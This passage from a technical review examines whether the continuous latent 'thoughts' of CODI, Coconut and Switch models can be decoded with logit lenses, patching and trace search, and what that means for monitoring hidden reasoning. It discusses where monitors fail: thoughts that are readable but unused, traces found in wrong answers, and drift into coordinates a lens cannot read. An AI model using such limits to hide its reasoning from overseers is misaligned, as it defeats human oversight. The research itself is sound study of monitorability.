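| Thought 2 | 28 | 28, self, 32, 24 |
| Thought 3 | !" | punctuation |
| Thought 4 | 28 | 28, self, 32, 30 |
| Thought 5 | >> | punctuation |
| Thought 6 | 28 | 28, self, 32, 30 |

A number can appear twice in a list because the vocabulary has separate tokens for it with and without a leading space. Both intermediate results appear at the top of the lists, and 24 already appears at the marker that opens latent mode. Shen and colleagues suggest that the punctuation indicates placeholders, positions where the model is still computing the next result. The ">>" may have a simpler explanation, since the training data puts that symbol at the end of every equation.

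They also listed the positions each thought attends to most. At the start marker, the list includes 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. At thought 2, it includes 4 and the start marker, and adding 4 to the start marker's 24 gives 28. But both lists also contain 41, and neither contains an operator, so a reader who didn't know the solution could construct several other calculations from them.

To check that such examples are typical, Shen and colleagues took the problems that the model answered correctly and looked for the reference results among the top five words. They found them in 97.1 percent of problems with one step, 83.9 percent with two, and 75.0 percent with three. If a problem counts only when all its results appear, the three-step figure implies a rate of about 91 percent per result ($0.91^3 \approx 0.75$), so the rate per result hardly falls with length.

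This is a lenient test. The lists for Walt's problem contain seven different numbers, two of which belong to the solution, and there is no baseline for how often small numbers would match by chance. The test also excludes problems the model answered incorrectly, where a reading would be most useful to a monitor. Dilgren and Wiegreffe examine the harder question of whether a reader can recover the whole solution.

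The thoughts may also contribute more than the decoded numbers. Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary GPT-2 on written reasoning that follows the decoded pattern, such as "20, 7, 27". It solved 34.0 percent of GSM8K problems, or 35.7 percent when the data included operators, while CODI solved 43.7 percent. They conclude that CODI learns more from its teacher than just intermediate results. But whatever else it learns could lie outside the thoughts, because CODI also learns to write complete equations and the comparison models don't.

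### Moving a number into another problem

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (December 2025), Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues separated the benefit of continuous thoughts from the benefit of learning written solutions. They trained one model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after six steps of latent reasoning. The three modes share all their weights, so the direct mode also benefits from the written solutions. On GSM8K, the model got 36.7 percent right when answering directly and 41.6 percent with continuous thoughts. Shen and colleagues had reported a much larger gap, 30.9 against 55.6 percent, with a similar base model but a separately trained direct-answer model. In the shared-weight model, continuous thoughts helped more on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, where they raised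 accuracy from 67.8 to 83.3 percent. They didn't help on CommonsenseQA.

Cywinski and colleagues wrote 20 templates for three-step word problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10 to make 1,000 prompts. In one prompt, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the 8 at the third vector and the 16 at the fifth. The researchers count the start marker's vector as the first, so these seem to be thoughts 2 and 4 in the table above. Most other positions had no clear reading. The final 24 did not appear, which they attribute to the training solutions leaving out the last step.

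The lens gave the intermediate results high probability even on prompts that the model got wrong. A monitor could therefore read these results even when the model fails, but a correct-looking sequence of results doesn't guarantee that the model will use it correctly.

Patching gave more direct evidence. Cywinski and colleagues overwrote one vector at a time with an average of the corresponding vectors from other prompts. Accuracy stayed the same when those prompts had the same intermediate result as the original, but when their result was different, accuracy fell notably at only the third and fifth vectors. Averaging over many prompts with the same result is more informative than swapping in a single vector because it keeps mainly what the prompts have in common.

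Cywinski and colleagues then tested whether patching in a different vector changed the answer to the one that vector implies. If the fifth vector holds 16 and the model adds 8 to it, replacing it with a vector that stands for 20 should change the answer from 24 to 28. The predicted answer was far more common after such a patch than after no patch or a patch with a random vector. It was still not very frequent, which they attribute to the prompt still pointing to the original answer.

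To weaken that competing route, they replaced the activations for the numbers in each prompt with averages over 50 versions of its template. The model could still process the type of problem but not its numbers, and it almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent with an intact prompt. Averaged thoughts from other prompts with the same intermediate results worked equally well, while averages from prompts with different results did not help. On these templates, the numbers that the lens displays therefore account for most of what the thoughts pass on. But more than half of the original accuracy did not return, so the model's success also depends heavily on access to the numbers in the question.

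This was a short project on problems with a fixed structure and exactly two intermediate results. Cywinski and colleagues also list linear probing among the tools that worked but give no results for it.

Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Scratchpad Thinking*, had meanwhile found a similar pattern in a CODI model based on the smallest GPT-2. They describe even-numbered steps as storing numbers and odd-numbered steps as computing with them. In Walt's problem, thought 2 would store the 28, and the thoughts that read as punctuation would compute with the stored numbers. They located numerical features in the thoughts with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features. Disturbing these features did the most damage at the storage steps. When they forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the computation steps.

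An informal LessWrong post, *latent reasoning sprint 4 pca analysis on codi*, reports that even and odd thoughts form separate groups along the two directions in which the hidden states vary most. This is consistent with the alternation, but the same grouping could appear if the hidden states only encoded each thought's position.

The pattern appeared with two base models and two sets of training data, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But both groups studied models trained on short arithmetic solutions, where each intermediate result is a number that usually fits in a single token. It is unclear what an even-numbered thought would store when a model reasons about why a plan might fail.

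### Tuned lenses fitted to text and to thoughts

Earlier posts in the same LessWrong series applied the tuned lens to the model that Cywinski and colleagues released. Their author fitted one lens to ordinary text positions, using 500 GSM8K samples, and another to CODI's thoughts. The lens fitted to thoughts decoded them less well than the lens fitted to text, and the author took this as a sign that the thoughts remain close to the geometry of text.

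A later post reported that the lens fitted to thoughts also failed on activations outside latent mode. On its own, this could suggest the opposite, that thoughts and text use different coordinates.

The two results are compatible, because the lens fitted to thoughts may have been poor. If it also used 500 problems, it was fitted to only about 3,000 thoughts, while the correction for each layer in a model of this size is a matrix with about four million entries. Its outputs also look like overfitting. From the sixth thought on, this lens always gave the marker that ends latent mode. A version fitted only to odd-numbered thoughts produced numbers nearly everywhere, including at positions before latent reasoning began, while one fitted only to even-numbered thoughts mostly produced words and line breaks. These lenses had learned what usually comes out at certain positions, so their failure elsewhere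 is weak evidence about how the thoughts are encoded.

The text-fitted lens provides somewhat better evidence. It was fitted to written text but still gave sensible numbers at thought positions, which would be surprising if training had moved the thoughts into an unrelated code. To measure how close the two codes are, one would fit both lenses to equal numbers of vectors and test each on new examples from both text and thoughts.

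The text-fitted lens also seemed to reveal the final answer in thoughts 1, 3 and 5, where the logit lens had missed it. The example was the team puzzle, and the post gives its answer as 10, but the correct answer is 24. Ten is the sum of the three numbers in the question, so the lens may have detected a wrong shortcut in the model's reasoning, or it may have produced a plausible small number. The same post reports that, over a larger set of problems, the final answer was easiest to detect in the even-numbered thoughts. This evidence does not yet show that CODI reaches its answer before it finishes reasoning.

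### Close correspondence, small effect

Chang and colleagues looked for correspondence between continuous thoughts and written reasoning in models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained with either Coconut or CODI. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, they averaged the thoughts that roughly lined up with each written step and compared the result with the hidden state at the end of that step. Besides the word matches and the linear map already described, they used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let each row of $Z$ hold the averaged thought for one problem and each row of $C$ the hidden state from its written step, both with their means removed. Then

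$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z, C) = \frac{\lVert Z^\top C \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z^\top Z \rVert_F \, \lVert C^\top C \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when problems that lie close together in one representation also lie close together in the other.

Chang and colleagues report strong alignment and describe the thoughts as faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning. But CKA is the wrong measure of language anchoring. Applying the same rotation $R$ to every thought changes $Z$ to $ZR$ but leaves all three norms in the formula unchanged, so a model could score just as high after its thoughts had drifted into coordinates that make the logit lens useless. Word matches test anchoring directly, and most of the top words did not match the written step.

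Their interventions also suggest that the thoughts play a modest role. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7 percent of answers. Keeping only the first still changed 8.7 percent, which only weakly supports their claim that the early thoughts are critical. Replacing all the thoughts with those from another problem changed 2.5 percent of answers, whereas doing the same with written reasoning changed 95.0 percent. They argue that the thoughts still transfer a plan, because the answer shifted in the donor problem's direction in 48.3 percent of cases, compared with 30.0 percent for written reasoning. If this is the share of cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, it is close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

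Making a small edit to a single early thought, in the direction that most favoured the correct answer, changed 24.1 percent of answers, more than removing all the thoughts did. This shows that later computation responds to the thoughts, but the researchers supplied the useful information by using the correct answer to choose the edit.

These figures are consistent with the results of Cywinski and colleagues, who also found that the model could answer many questions without its thoughts. But they limit how useful a good reading is to a monitor. If removing every thought leaves nine in ten answers intact, a decoded thought can accurately describe something the model computed without explaining why it gave its answer.

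### Chains in which every step depends on the last

Word problems leave it unclear how many steps a model actually takes. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which the correct intermediate states are known exactly. The model receives numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and has to compute

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50},$$

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first hop gives $6 \times 9 + 1 = 55$, which leaves 5, and the second gives $5 \times 4 + 1 = 21$. The answer is 21, and the 5 is what Liang and Pan call a bridge state. They trained a small CODI transformer with three layers and six thoughts, whose teacher task is to write out the states in order.

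On two-hop problems, the lens showed the bridge state $s_2$ in all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Linear probes recovered it almost perfectly, where chance was 2 percent. The last input, $x_3$, was absent from the thoughts. When Liang and Pan corrupted $x_3$, restoring the original thoughts had no effect, while restoring the state at the position just before the answer recovered every answer. So the model computes $s_2$ during the thoughts and combines it with $x_3$ only just before it answers.

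Liang and Pan ran two further experiments to test where the model reads $s_2$ from. In the first, they took two problems with the same $x_3$ but different bridge states, and copied the state at one position from one problem into the other. In the second, they blocked the answer position's attention to the thoughts and both markers, except for one position at a time.

| Position | Swaps that produced the other problem's answer | Accuracy with only this position open |
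|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

Swapping the start marker has a large effect because all the thoughts follow from it, although the answer position doesn't read it directly. At thoughts 5 and 6, the result depends on the type of intervention. Swapping the bridge state that the lens shows there has almost no effect, but the model still gets a fair number of answers right when it can read only from these thoughts. They appear to hold spare copies of the state that the model doesn't use when earlier thoughts contain it too, so the weak swap effect alone doesn't show that the lens reading is spurious.

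Three-hop problems have two bridge states, $s_2$ and $s_3$. In most training runs, $s_2$ became readable in the early thoughts and $s_3$ near the end marker, and their effects under patching appeared at about the same points. In these runs, the model reasoned step by step in the order a person would write. In some runs, only $s_3$ appeared.

From four hops on, only the last bridge state is reliably readable, sometimes along with the one before it. This remained true at 31 hops, with 1 to 20 thoughts, and with two to seven layers. Linear probes did not find the missing states at the thoughts or at the input positions either, so a simple change of coordinates can't explain their absence.

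Liang and Pan's explanation is that the model hardly needs them. If an input is 10, a previous state of 3 gives $3 \times 10 + 1 = 31$, and a previous state of 8 gives 81, which is also 31 modulo 50. Multiplying by 10 merges the 50 possible states into 5, and later steps cannot separate them again. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and so merge states. In a long list, the last such input is usually very near the end, so most of what came before it no longer matters.

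A prime number such as 41 has no such inputs, so every state depends on the whole history, and CODI mostly fails. On lists of up to 32 numbers, its accuracy was 8.7 percent with 41 and 44.0 percent with 50, while a model that wrote out its steps scored 100 percent on both. With 41, the lens also stopped showing the last bridge state. This shouldn't be counted as a failure of the lens, since a model that gets almost everything wrong may have no correct state to show. A second task, which used lookup tables instead of multiplication, gave the same pattern. At five hops, the model's thoughts showed a full sequence when every table merged states, only the late states when some tables did, and no clear sequence when none did.

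### What the written teacher contributes

Liang and Pan removed parts of CODI's training to find out which were necessary, as did Shen and colleagues. The results are relevant to why the thoughts are readable.

In Liang and Pan's 31-hop task, dropping the term that matches the student's hidden state to the teacher's made little difference, and the last bridge state stayed readable. When they also dropped the teacher's writing task, so that the model learned only from final answers, the state no longer appeared reliably. Shen and colleagues found a similar effect with GPT-2. When a separate, frozen model served as teacher and the student never learned to write reasoning, accuracy fell from 43.7 to 27.1 percent and the decoded thoughts were no longer meaningful. Also teaching the student to write reasoning brought accuracy back to 42.2 percent.

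This supports the idea that anchoring comes mainly from the shared weights, which have to represent "24" in a way that can produce the word. The matching term serves a different purpose. Without it, Shen and colleagues' model still wrote good solutions but solved only 24.5 percent of problems with its thoughts, as if it had learned two unrelated tasks. This evidence is limited because readability and competence fell together, and a model that has not learned to compute an intermediate result will fail any readout, however it encodes its thoughts.

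By contrast, Liang and Pan also report that an ordinary three-layer transformer, trained on final answers with no written steps or continuous thoughts, developed a complete and readable sequence of states at its input positions. A five-layer version did not. The mix of list lengths in training may explain the three-layer result. Their CODI training includes shorter lists as well as long ones. If the ordinary model was trained on the same mixture, a state halfway through a long list was also the final answer to a shorter one, so the model had been trained to output it. Training on answers alone could then keep thoughts readable when the intermediate results are of a kind that the model also gives as answers.

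Cywinski and colleagues had expected CODI's thoughts to be only weakly tied to language. They suggest that the thoughts may have become more word-like because CODI learned to reason in words at the same time, and warn that more capable models with broader training could be much harder to read. They think models trained purely by reinforcement learning, without a teacher that writes out its reasoning, might develop "more alien representations" on which the logit lens works less well, but they did not train such a model. Liang and Pan's answer-only version comes closest, but it never had a teacher, whereas reinforcement learning usually starts with a model that has already learned to reason from written steps.

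## Recovering and checking whole reasoning traces

The CODI studies mostly looked for individual numbers in the thoughts. Someone monitoring a model would want the whole solution, in order, and some assurance that the model followed it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested how much of this they could recover from CODI and Coconut, each built on the smallest GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B. When the models solved an arithmetic problem, the thoughts usually contained the intermediate results of a known solution. On two sets of logic problems, the models gave the same answers without their thoughts, so there was little point in decoding them.

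### Stopping the model early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested how many thoughts a model needs by inserting the end marker after zero to five thoughts and comparing each answer with the one the model gives after the usual six. In one problem, Baldur fetches 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres, which makes 55 litres a day. The model answers 85 after no thoughts or one, 55 after two, 165 after three, and 55 from four onwards. The first match with the six-thought answer is therefore at two thoughts, and the stable match, after which the answer no longer changes, is at four.

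They did the same with models that reason in writing, removing one whole step at a time. The table gives the average share of the reasoning that each model needed to reach a stable match. The arithmetic problems are the GSM8K test set. ProsQA and PrOntoQA are logic puzzles about invented categories ("Each vumpus is a brimpus"). In ProsQA, the model has to decide which of two categories someone belongs to, and in PrOntoQA, whether a statement is true.

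| Model | Arithmetic | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 53.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Written reasoning, Llama | 90.6% | 74.7% | 54.7% |
| Coconut, Llama | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CODI, Llama | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On arithmetic, Coconut needed about four of its six thoughts on GPT-2 and between one and two on Llama. On the logic puzzles, both methods reached an answer before the first thought.

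An unchanged answer is stronger evidence here than a changed one, because these models were always evaluated with six thoughts and an unfamiliar early end marker could change the answer by itself. In a second test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoided this by keeping all six thoughts but replacing each one with the average thought at that position, which removes whatever is specific to the problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic, it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI on GPT-2, and by 5.8 points for Coconut and 25.0 for CODI on Llama. So most of these models rely on their thoughts for arithmetic, but Coconut on Llama relies on them much less.

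### Giving every mode the same training

Coconut on GPT-2 solves 98.0 percent of ProsQA logic problems, compared with 76.0 percent for a model trained to answer directly and 74.2 percent for one that reasons in writing. If Coconut's continuous thoughts contribute nothing, something else must explain its advantage.

The most obvious candidate explanation is training, since Coconut sees written solutions during its curriculum and the direct-answer model never does. Cywinski and colleagues had controlled for this in CODI by training one model to answer directly, with written reasoning, and with latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe extended this control to Coconut and the logic puzzles. Any gap that remains between the direct and latent modes should come from the thoughts themselves.

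| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, thoughts | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| Coconut, Llama | 29.2% | 30.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CODI, Llama | 36.1% | 33.7% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

On ProsQA the gap disappears. The curriculum taught the model to solve the puzzles, and it can do so without any thoughts.

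The arithmetic columns need more caution to interpret. In the combined model, Coconut on GPT-2 gained nothing from its thoughts, but it scored only 22.1 percent with them, compared with 33.1 percent when trained separately. Learning three modes at once seems to have made the latent mode worse. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also chose the checkpoint with the best balance across the modes, which may not be the best one for latent reasoning. They decoded traces from the separately trained models, where replacing the thoughts with averages hurt performance a lot.

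These findings also change the interpretation of Coconut's probabilities on ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues took as a sign that the model explores several branches of a problem at once. They noted that the first thought favours one category, with some probability on the second and third, and that the next thought favours the leading category even more. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading category was the model's final answer. A model that already has its answer and becomes more confident in it would produce the same pattern without searching.

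*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) takes a similar view of Coconut because perturbing the thoughts in its experiments had little effect on later reasoning. It describes the thoughts as placeholders and suggests that Coconut's gains may come from shortcuts in the data. PrOntoQA has such a shortcut. If Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus, and vumpuses belong to more categories than lorpuses do, the vumpus branch is the right one. Always taking the branch with the most onward links solves every problem in the set, and a model can find that branch by counting how often the question mentions each name. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't show that their models do this, but it would explain why the models need no intermediate steps. "Placeholder" is too strong as a general description of Coconut's thoughts, because the GPT-2 version lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic when its thoughts were replaced with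 averages.

### Searching for a known solution

For the arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a procedure they call backtracking search to check whether a gold reasoning trace, the dataset's reference solution, appears in the thoughts. In Carmen's puzzle, the trace forms a tree. The answer, 70, depends on 30 and 40. The 30 depends on 10 and 3, and the 40 depends on 5 and 8.

The search starts where the model writes its answer and requires 70 to be among the logit lens's top ten words there. It then goes through the thoughts from last to first, looking for 30 and 40 in the top ten. Once it finds 30, it looks for 10 and 3 at earlier positions, and once it finds 40, it looks for 5 and 8. The search succeeds if it finds every number in the tree, and for Coconut on GPT-2 it finds all seven. It ignores operators because the lens rarely shows any, so a successful search doesn't show whether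 the model added 30 and 40 or did something else with them.

This is a stricter test than Shen and colleagues' count because the numbers have to appear in a workable order. On problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the search found the dataset's own solution 54 percent of the time. Many problems have more than one valid solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe added alternatives from another version of the dataset, which gave a median of five per problem. The rate rose to 65 percent, and then to 93 percent when they also let the search take operands directly from the question.

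For the other three models, letting the search use numbers from the question makes an even larger difference. It found a gold trace for 65 to 71 percent of correct answers when it could use those numbers, and for 8 to 17 percent when it couldn't. In one example from CODI on GPT-2, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, 4 yogurts cost $5, and the question is what he spends in 30 days. The steps are 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15, and 5 × 15 = 75. The lens shows 60 at the start marker and 15 at thoughts 2, 4 and 6, and the model answers 75. But the lists don't include all of the numbers 2, 30, 4 and 5, so the search fails unless it can take them from the question.

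The allowance is reasonable, because the model can attend to the question and doesn't need to copy its numbers into the thoughts. But it makes the test much easier. In Carmen's puzzle, the thoughts have to supply only 30 and 40. In a two-step problem, they have to supply one number, and in a one-step problem, none. The figures of 65 to 93 percent therefore mean that the intermediate results are usually present in a suitable order, not that the thoughts contain complete equations.

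### Chance matches, wrong answers and long solutions

With ten words at each of seven positions, a search could find a solution by chance. As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions of the same length from other problems. They found at least one of the five in only 2 to 8 percent of cases, even when those solutions used numbers from the question.

The true margin is probably smaller than this suggests. Each random solution ends in another problem's answer, so most presumably fail the first check, before the search reaches the thoughts. A harder baseline would skip that check and use wrong solutions made from the same question's numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15 for the question about Carmen.

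On problems that the models got wrong, the search still found a gold trace 24 to 36 percent of the time. One of these problems, for Coconut on GPT-2, concerns Bailey, who receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. She must have started with 100 − 40 = 60. The lens gives these readings:

| Position | Numbers among the top words |
|---|---|
| Start marker | 5, 8 |
| Thought 1 | 40 |
| Thought 3 | 100 |
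| Thought 4 | 140 |
| Answer | 140 first, 60 lower down |

Every number in the correct solution appears in order, but the model answered 140, apparently because it added the allowance instead of subtracting it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that in such cases the lens shows an incorrect trace more strongly than the correct one. A reader who knew only the gold trace would conclude that the model had solved the problem correctly, so finding a trace does not establish that the model followed it.

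Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the gap between right and wrong answers as their main evidence that the models use these traces. Part of that gap comes from the search procedure, which requires the correct answer to be among the top ten words at the answer position. Only 46.5 to 56.0 percent of the problems that the models got wrong met this requirement. Among those that did, the success rate must lie between 43 and 77 percent, depending on how the figures pair up across models, which isn't far below the 65 to 93 percent for correct answers. The intermediate results may therefore be nearly as readable in many failed attempts as in successful ones, as Cywinski and colleagues also found with CODI.

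Longer solutions are harder to recover. With numbers from the question, the recovery rate for Coconut on GPT-2 drops from 99 percent for two steps to 38 percent for five, and for CODI on GPT-2 it drops from 85 to 20 percent. Some decline is inevitable because a five-step solution has four intermediate results to find instead of one. But if each were as easy to find as the one in a two-step solution, the rates would fall only to $0.99^4 \approx 96$ percent and $0.85^4 \approx 52$ percent.

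Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for long traces. Skipped steps may also contribute. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 36 and Rani has 46. The gold trace computes 36 + 40 = 76 and then 76 + 46 = 122. Coconut's thoughts show 36, 46 and 122, but not 76, which suggests that the model added all three numbers at once. The search counts this as a failure because the alternative solutions always have as many steps as the original. Combining steps would help a model with only six thoughts fit in a long solution.

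Two other kinds of failure come from the lens. In a problem about watermelons, the model apparently represents 30 percent as "30", while the gold trace requires both 30 and 100. In another problem, the lens shows 210 and 2100 where the intermediate result 21 should appear. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue from such cases that their rates are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. This is plausible for missed traces, but the search can also inflate the rates by assembling a trace from numbers that the model never combined.

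### Changing the question to check a step

Backtracking needs a known solution, which a monitor usually won't have. Forward chaining, the second method in the paper, builds a solution from the thoughts and tests it. At each position, it takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It then looks for a calculation that gives this number, using numbers from the question, the results of earlier steps, and numbers the lens decodes at slightly earlier positions. Since several calculations may fit, it changes a number in the question, runs the model again, and checks whether the decoded result changes as it should if the proposed calculation is right.

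Dilgren and Wiegreffe illustrate this with CODI on Llama. Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The solution is 22 − 5 = 17, then 22 + 17 = 39, then 39 × 10 = 390. At thought 2, the top number is 17, and two calculations could explain it:

| Change to the question | Decoded number | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | 22 − 5 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
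| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three. The method gives each candidate its own three tests. The tests for 22 − 5 used 21 instead of 22 as the third change, and the candidate passed them all. After every position has been checked, forward chaining starts from the step that produces the model's answer and works backwards, collecting the steps it depends on. The trace counts as verified if each of its steps passes enough tests.

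It is unclear how many tests a step should have to pass. The wrong calculation, 5 + 22 − 10, passes one of its three tests, so it would count as verified under the most lenient standard. But requiring all three rejects some correct steps, because the model can make a mistake on an altered question. For example, changing 5 to 6 should have made the total 38 and the answer 380, but the top number at thought 4 was 40, with 38 second, and the model answered 400. The step from 39 to 390 therefore failed its test, even though the lens correctly showed where the calculation went wrong.

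The example also casts some doubt on whether thoughts follow the order of a written solution. The total, 39, is already the top number at thought 1, before the 17 appears at thought 2. When Ali's medals changed to 23 or 21, the number at thought 1 changed to 41 or 37, the correct totals, so the 39 was neither a coincidence nor left over from the training data. The model apparently computed the sum before one of its parts appeared in the lens. Forward chaining discards this early reading because it finds no calculation that explains the number.

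For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found and verified a trace for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84 percent when it had to pass two, and 67 percent when it had to pass all three. The last figure is the most informative because a wrong calculation can easily pass one test. It is also stronger evidence than the 93 percent from backtracking, since the lens reading has to change correctly when the question changes, not just contain the expected numbers.

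It still doesn't show that the answer depends on the thoughts. Changing the question affects everything the model computes afterwards, including any route from question to answer that bypasses the thoughts. Patching a single thought would test this more directly.

For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases and so miscalculates, and that a missing trace could warn a user that the answer is unreliable. This warning may work, but a missing trace doesn't always mean that the thoughts are unreadable. When Ali had 21 medals, thoughts 1 and 4 showed the correct total of 37, but the model answered 367 instead of 370. No sensible calculation turns 37 into 367, so forward chaining could not have explained the answer, even though the earlier thoughts were easy to read.

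The method also applies to only a narrow range of tasks. Each number must be a single token and appear only once in the problem, which left 460 of the 1,319 test problems. The possible operations must be few and known in advance. Every step must also trace back to something in the question, because steps that depend on outside knowledge can't be checked by editing the question. Logic puzzles are difficult because many different steps have the same result, "true" or "false".

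### Curriculum and distillation compared

Coconut and CODI both learn from written steps, but their thoughts are not equally readable. On GPT-2, Coconut's thoughts often contain both operands and results, while CODI's mostly contain results. Neither method trains its thoughts to match particular words, so the difference must come from less direct effects of training.

The base model also matters. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama changed CODI's share of verified traces by at most 8 percentage points, and its intermediate results usually remained the top-ranked numbers. Coconut's share fell by as much as 49 points, and the operands mostly disappeared from the lists. Tests on GPT-2 alone would have made Coconut's curriculum look like the better method for readability, which the Llama results don't support.

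Coconut's training differed between GPT-2 and Llama, so we can't attribute its decline to model size. On GPT-2, Coconut had two thoughts for each written step, which may leave room for operands in one and the result in the other. The Llama version had one thought per step and trained for 10 epochs instead of 50, with one epoch per stage instead of three. Replacing its thoughts with averages had little effect, which shows that it barely used them. A model that can solve a problem from the question alone has little need to store intermediate results where a lens could find them.

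CODI's stability also has limits. The alternation between storing and computing that Goyal and colleagues described appears in CODI on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not find it in Coconut, and it was irregular in their CODI model on Llama. CODI on Llama also spreads its probability over far more words. Its top 5,000 words together hold about as much probability as the top ten in CODI on GPT-2. The right numbers still rank highly, but by this measure the thoughts are much less like confident predictions of a word.

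Models trained on written steps already differ this much from one another, which complicates any comparison with reinforcement learning. If one of the two Coconut models had been trained with rewards, a difference caused by the base model and the training schedule could easily have been attributed to the reward. To separate these causes, a comparison has to start both kinds of training from the same checkpoint.

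Coconut's schedule on GPT-2 also gives a hint about training on answers alone. Its stages take up only about the first dozen of the 50 epochs. After that, at least for problems with up to three steps, the loss covers only the final answer. Yet this is the most readable of the four models. If Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested a checkpoint from late in the run, dozens of epochs without any written steps had not erased the intermediate results. This suggests that removing the written target doesn't by itself make thoughts unreadable, although this was supervised training on correct answers, not reinforcement learning, and the thoughts had probably become readable before it began.

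Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results "may be an artifact" of training on gold reasoning traces. The traces they recovered are the kind of solution that all four models, across both methods, had been trained to reproduce. They expect the logit lens to work less well on models with weaker ties to natural language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

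## Experiments before and after reinforcement learning

The most direct test of drift would be to read the thoughts of a model like Dilgren and Wiegreffe's with the logit lens, train the model further with rewards for correct answers, and then read its thoughts again the same way. Researchers have done the training step at least four times. They compared performance before and after it, and in one case they also repeated a set of interventions on the thoughts. None of them reports logit lens readings from both before and after the training, so their results are only indirect evidence about drift.

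If reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on Carmen's puzzle, the thoughts may have played no part in the improvement, since the same update also changes how the model processes the question and writes the answer. Training could also change how much the model relies on its thoughts. If it learns to multiply 10 by 3 again just before answering, a thought may still read as "30" although nothing uses it. Or the thought may stop reading as "30" but serve the same function in new coordinates, as in the rotation argument. Each kind of change therefore needs its own test. Accuracy scores measure changes in performance, interventions measure changes in reliance, and repeated readouts measure changes in readability.

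*When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of thoughts that are readable but have little influence. Task labels stayed decodable from the continuous thoughts of two model families, and the politics label was decodable at all five thought positions. But changing this information in the last thought, just before the model began to write, had little effect on the text.

### Switch: blocks of thoughts inside written reasoning

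Yang and colleagues published Switch in June 2026, and it will appear in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They built it on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Switch writes most of its reasoning as ordinary text. When it emits an entry marker, it changes to hidden-state recurrence for at least four thoughts, then emits an exit marker and returns to text.

The training had three phases. First, the researchers marked the stretches of written mathematics solutions where the base model was least certain of the next word, and trained the model to put the markers around them. Second, a latent curriculum replaced the text between the markers with thoughts, adding two per stage and converting all the marked stretches at once. Converting one stretch at a time worked less well, perhaps because the model could then predict the remaining text without computing anything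 useful in its thoughts. Third, they trained the model with GRPO. The reward depended mainly on a correct answer, with smaller terms for well-formed markers and for using thoughts on the way to a correct answer. It did not depend on what the thoughts contained.

The continuous thoughts receive no gradients in this phase, despite the abstract's claim, so any drift in Switch would be a side effect of how the reward changed the model's writing.

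Yang and colleagues tested the model on MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition problems. They report that its accuracy on problems where it used thoughts rose from 66.7 to 79.3 percent during training, while the share of problems on which it used thoughts fell from 81 to 58 percent. The researchers attribute the rise in accuracy to reinforcement learning alone and conclude that the model learned to pick the problems where thoughts help.

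The two accuracies are measured on different sets of problems, so the whole rise could come from a change in which problems the model uses thoughts on. For example, the model might use thoughts on 81 of 100 problems before reinforcement learning and solve 54 of those, or 66.7 percent. If it then stopped using thoughts on 23 of the 81, 15 of which it had been failing, it would solve 46 of the remaining 58, or 79.3 percent, without having become better at any of them.

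The appendix also casts doubt on the rise itself. It gives these MATH-500 results for the training run that the paper analyses:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy, all problems | Accuracy, problems with thoughts | Share of problems with thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
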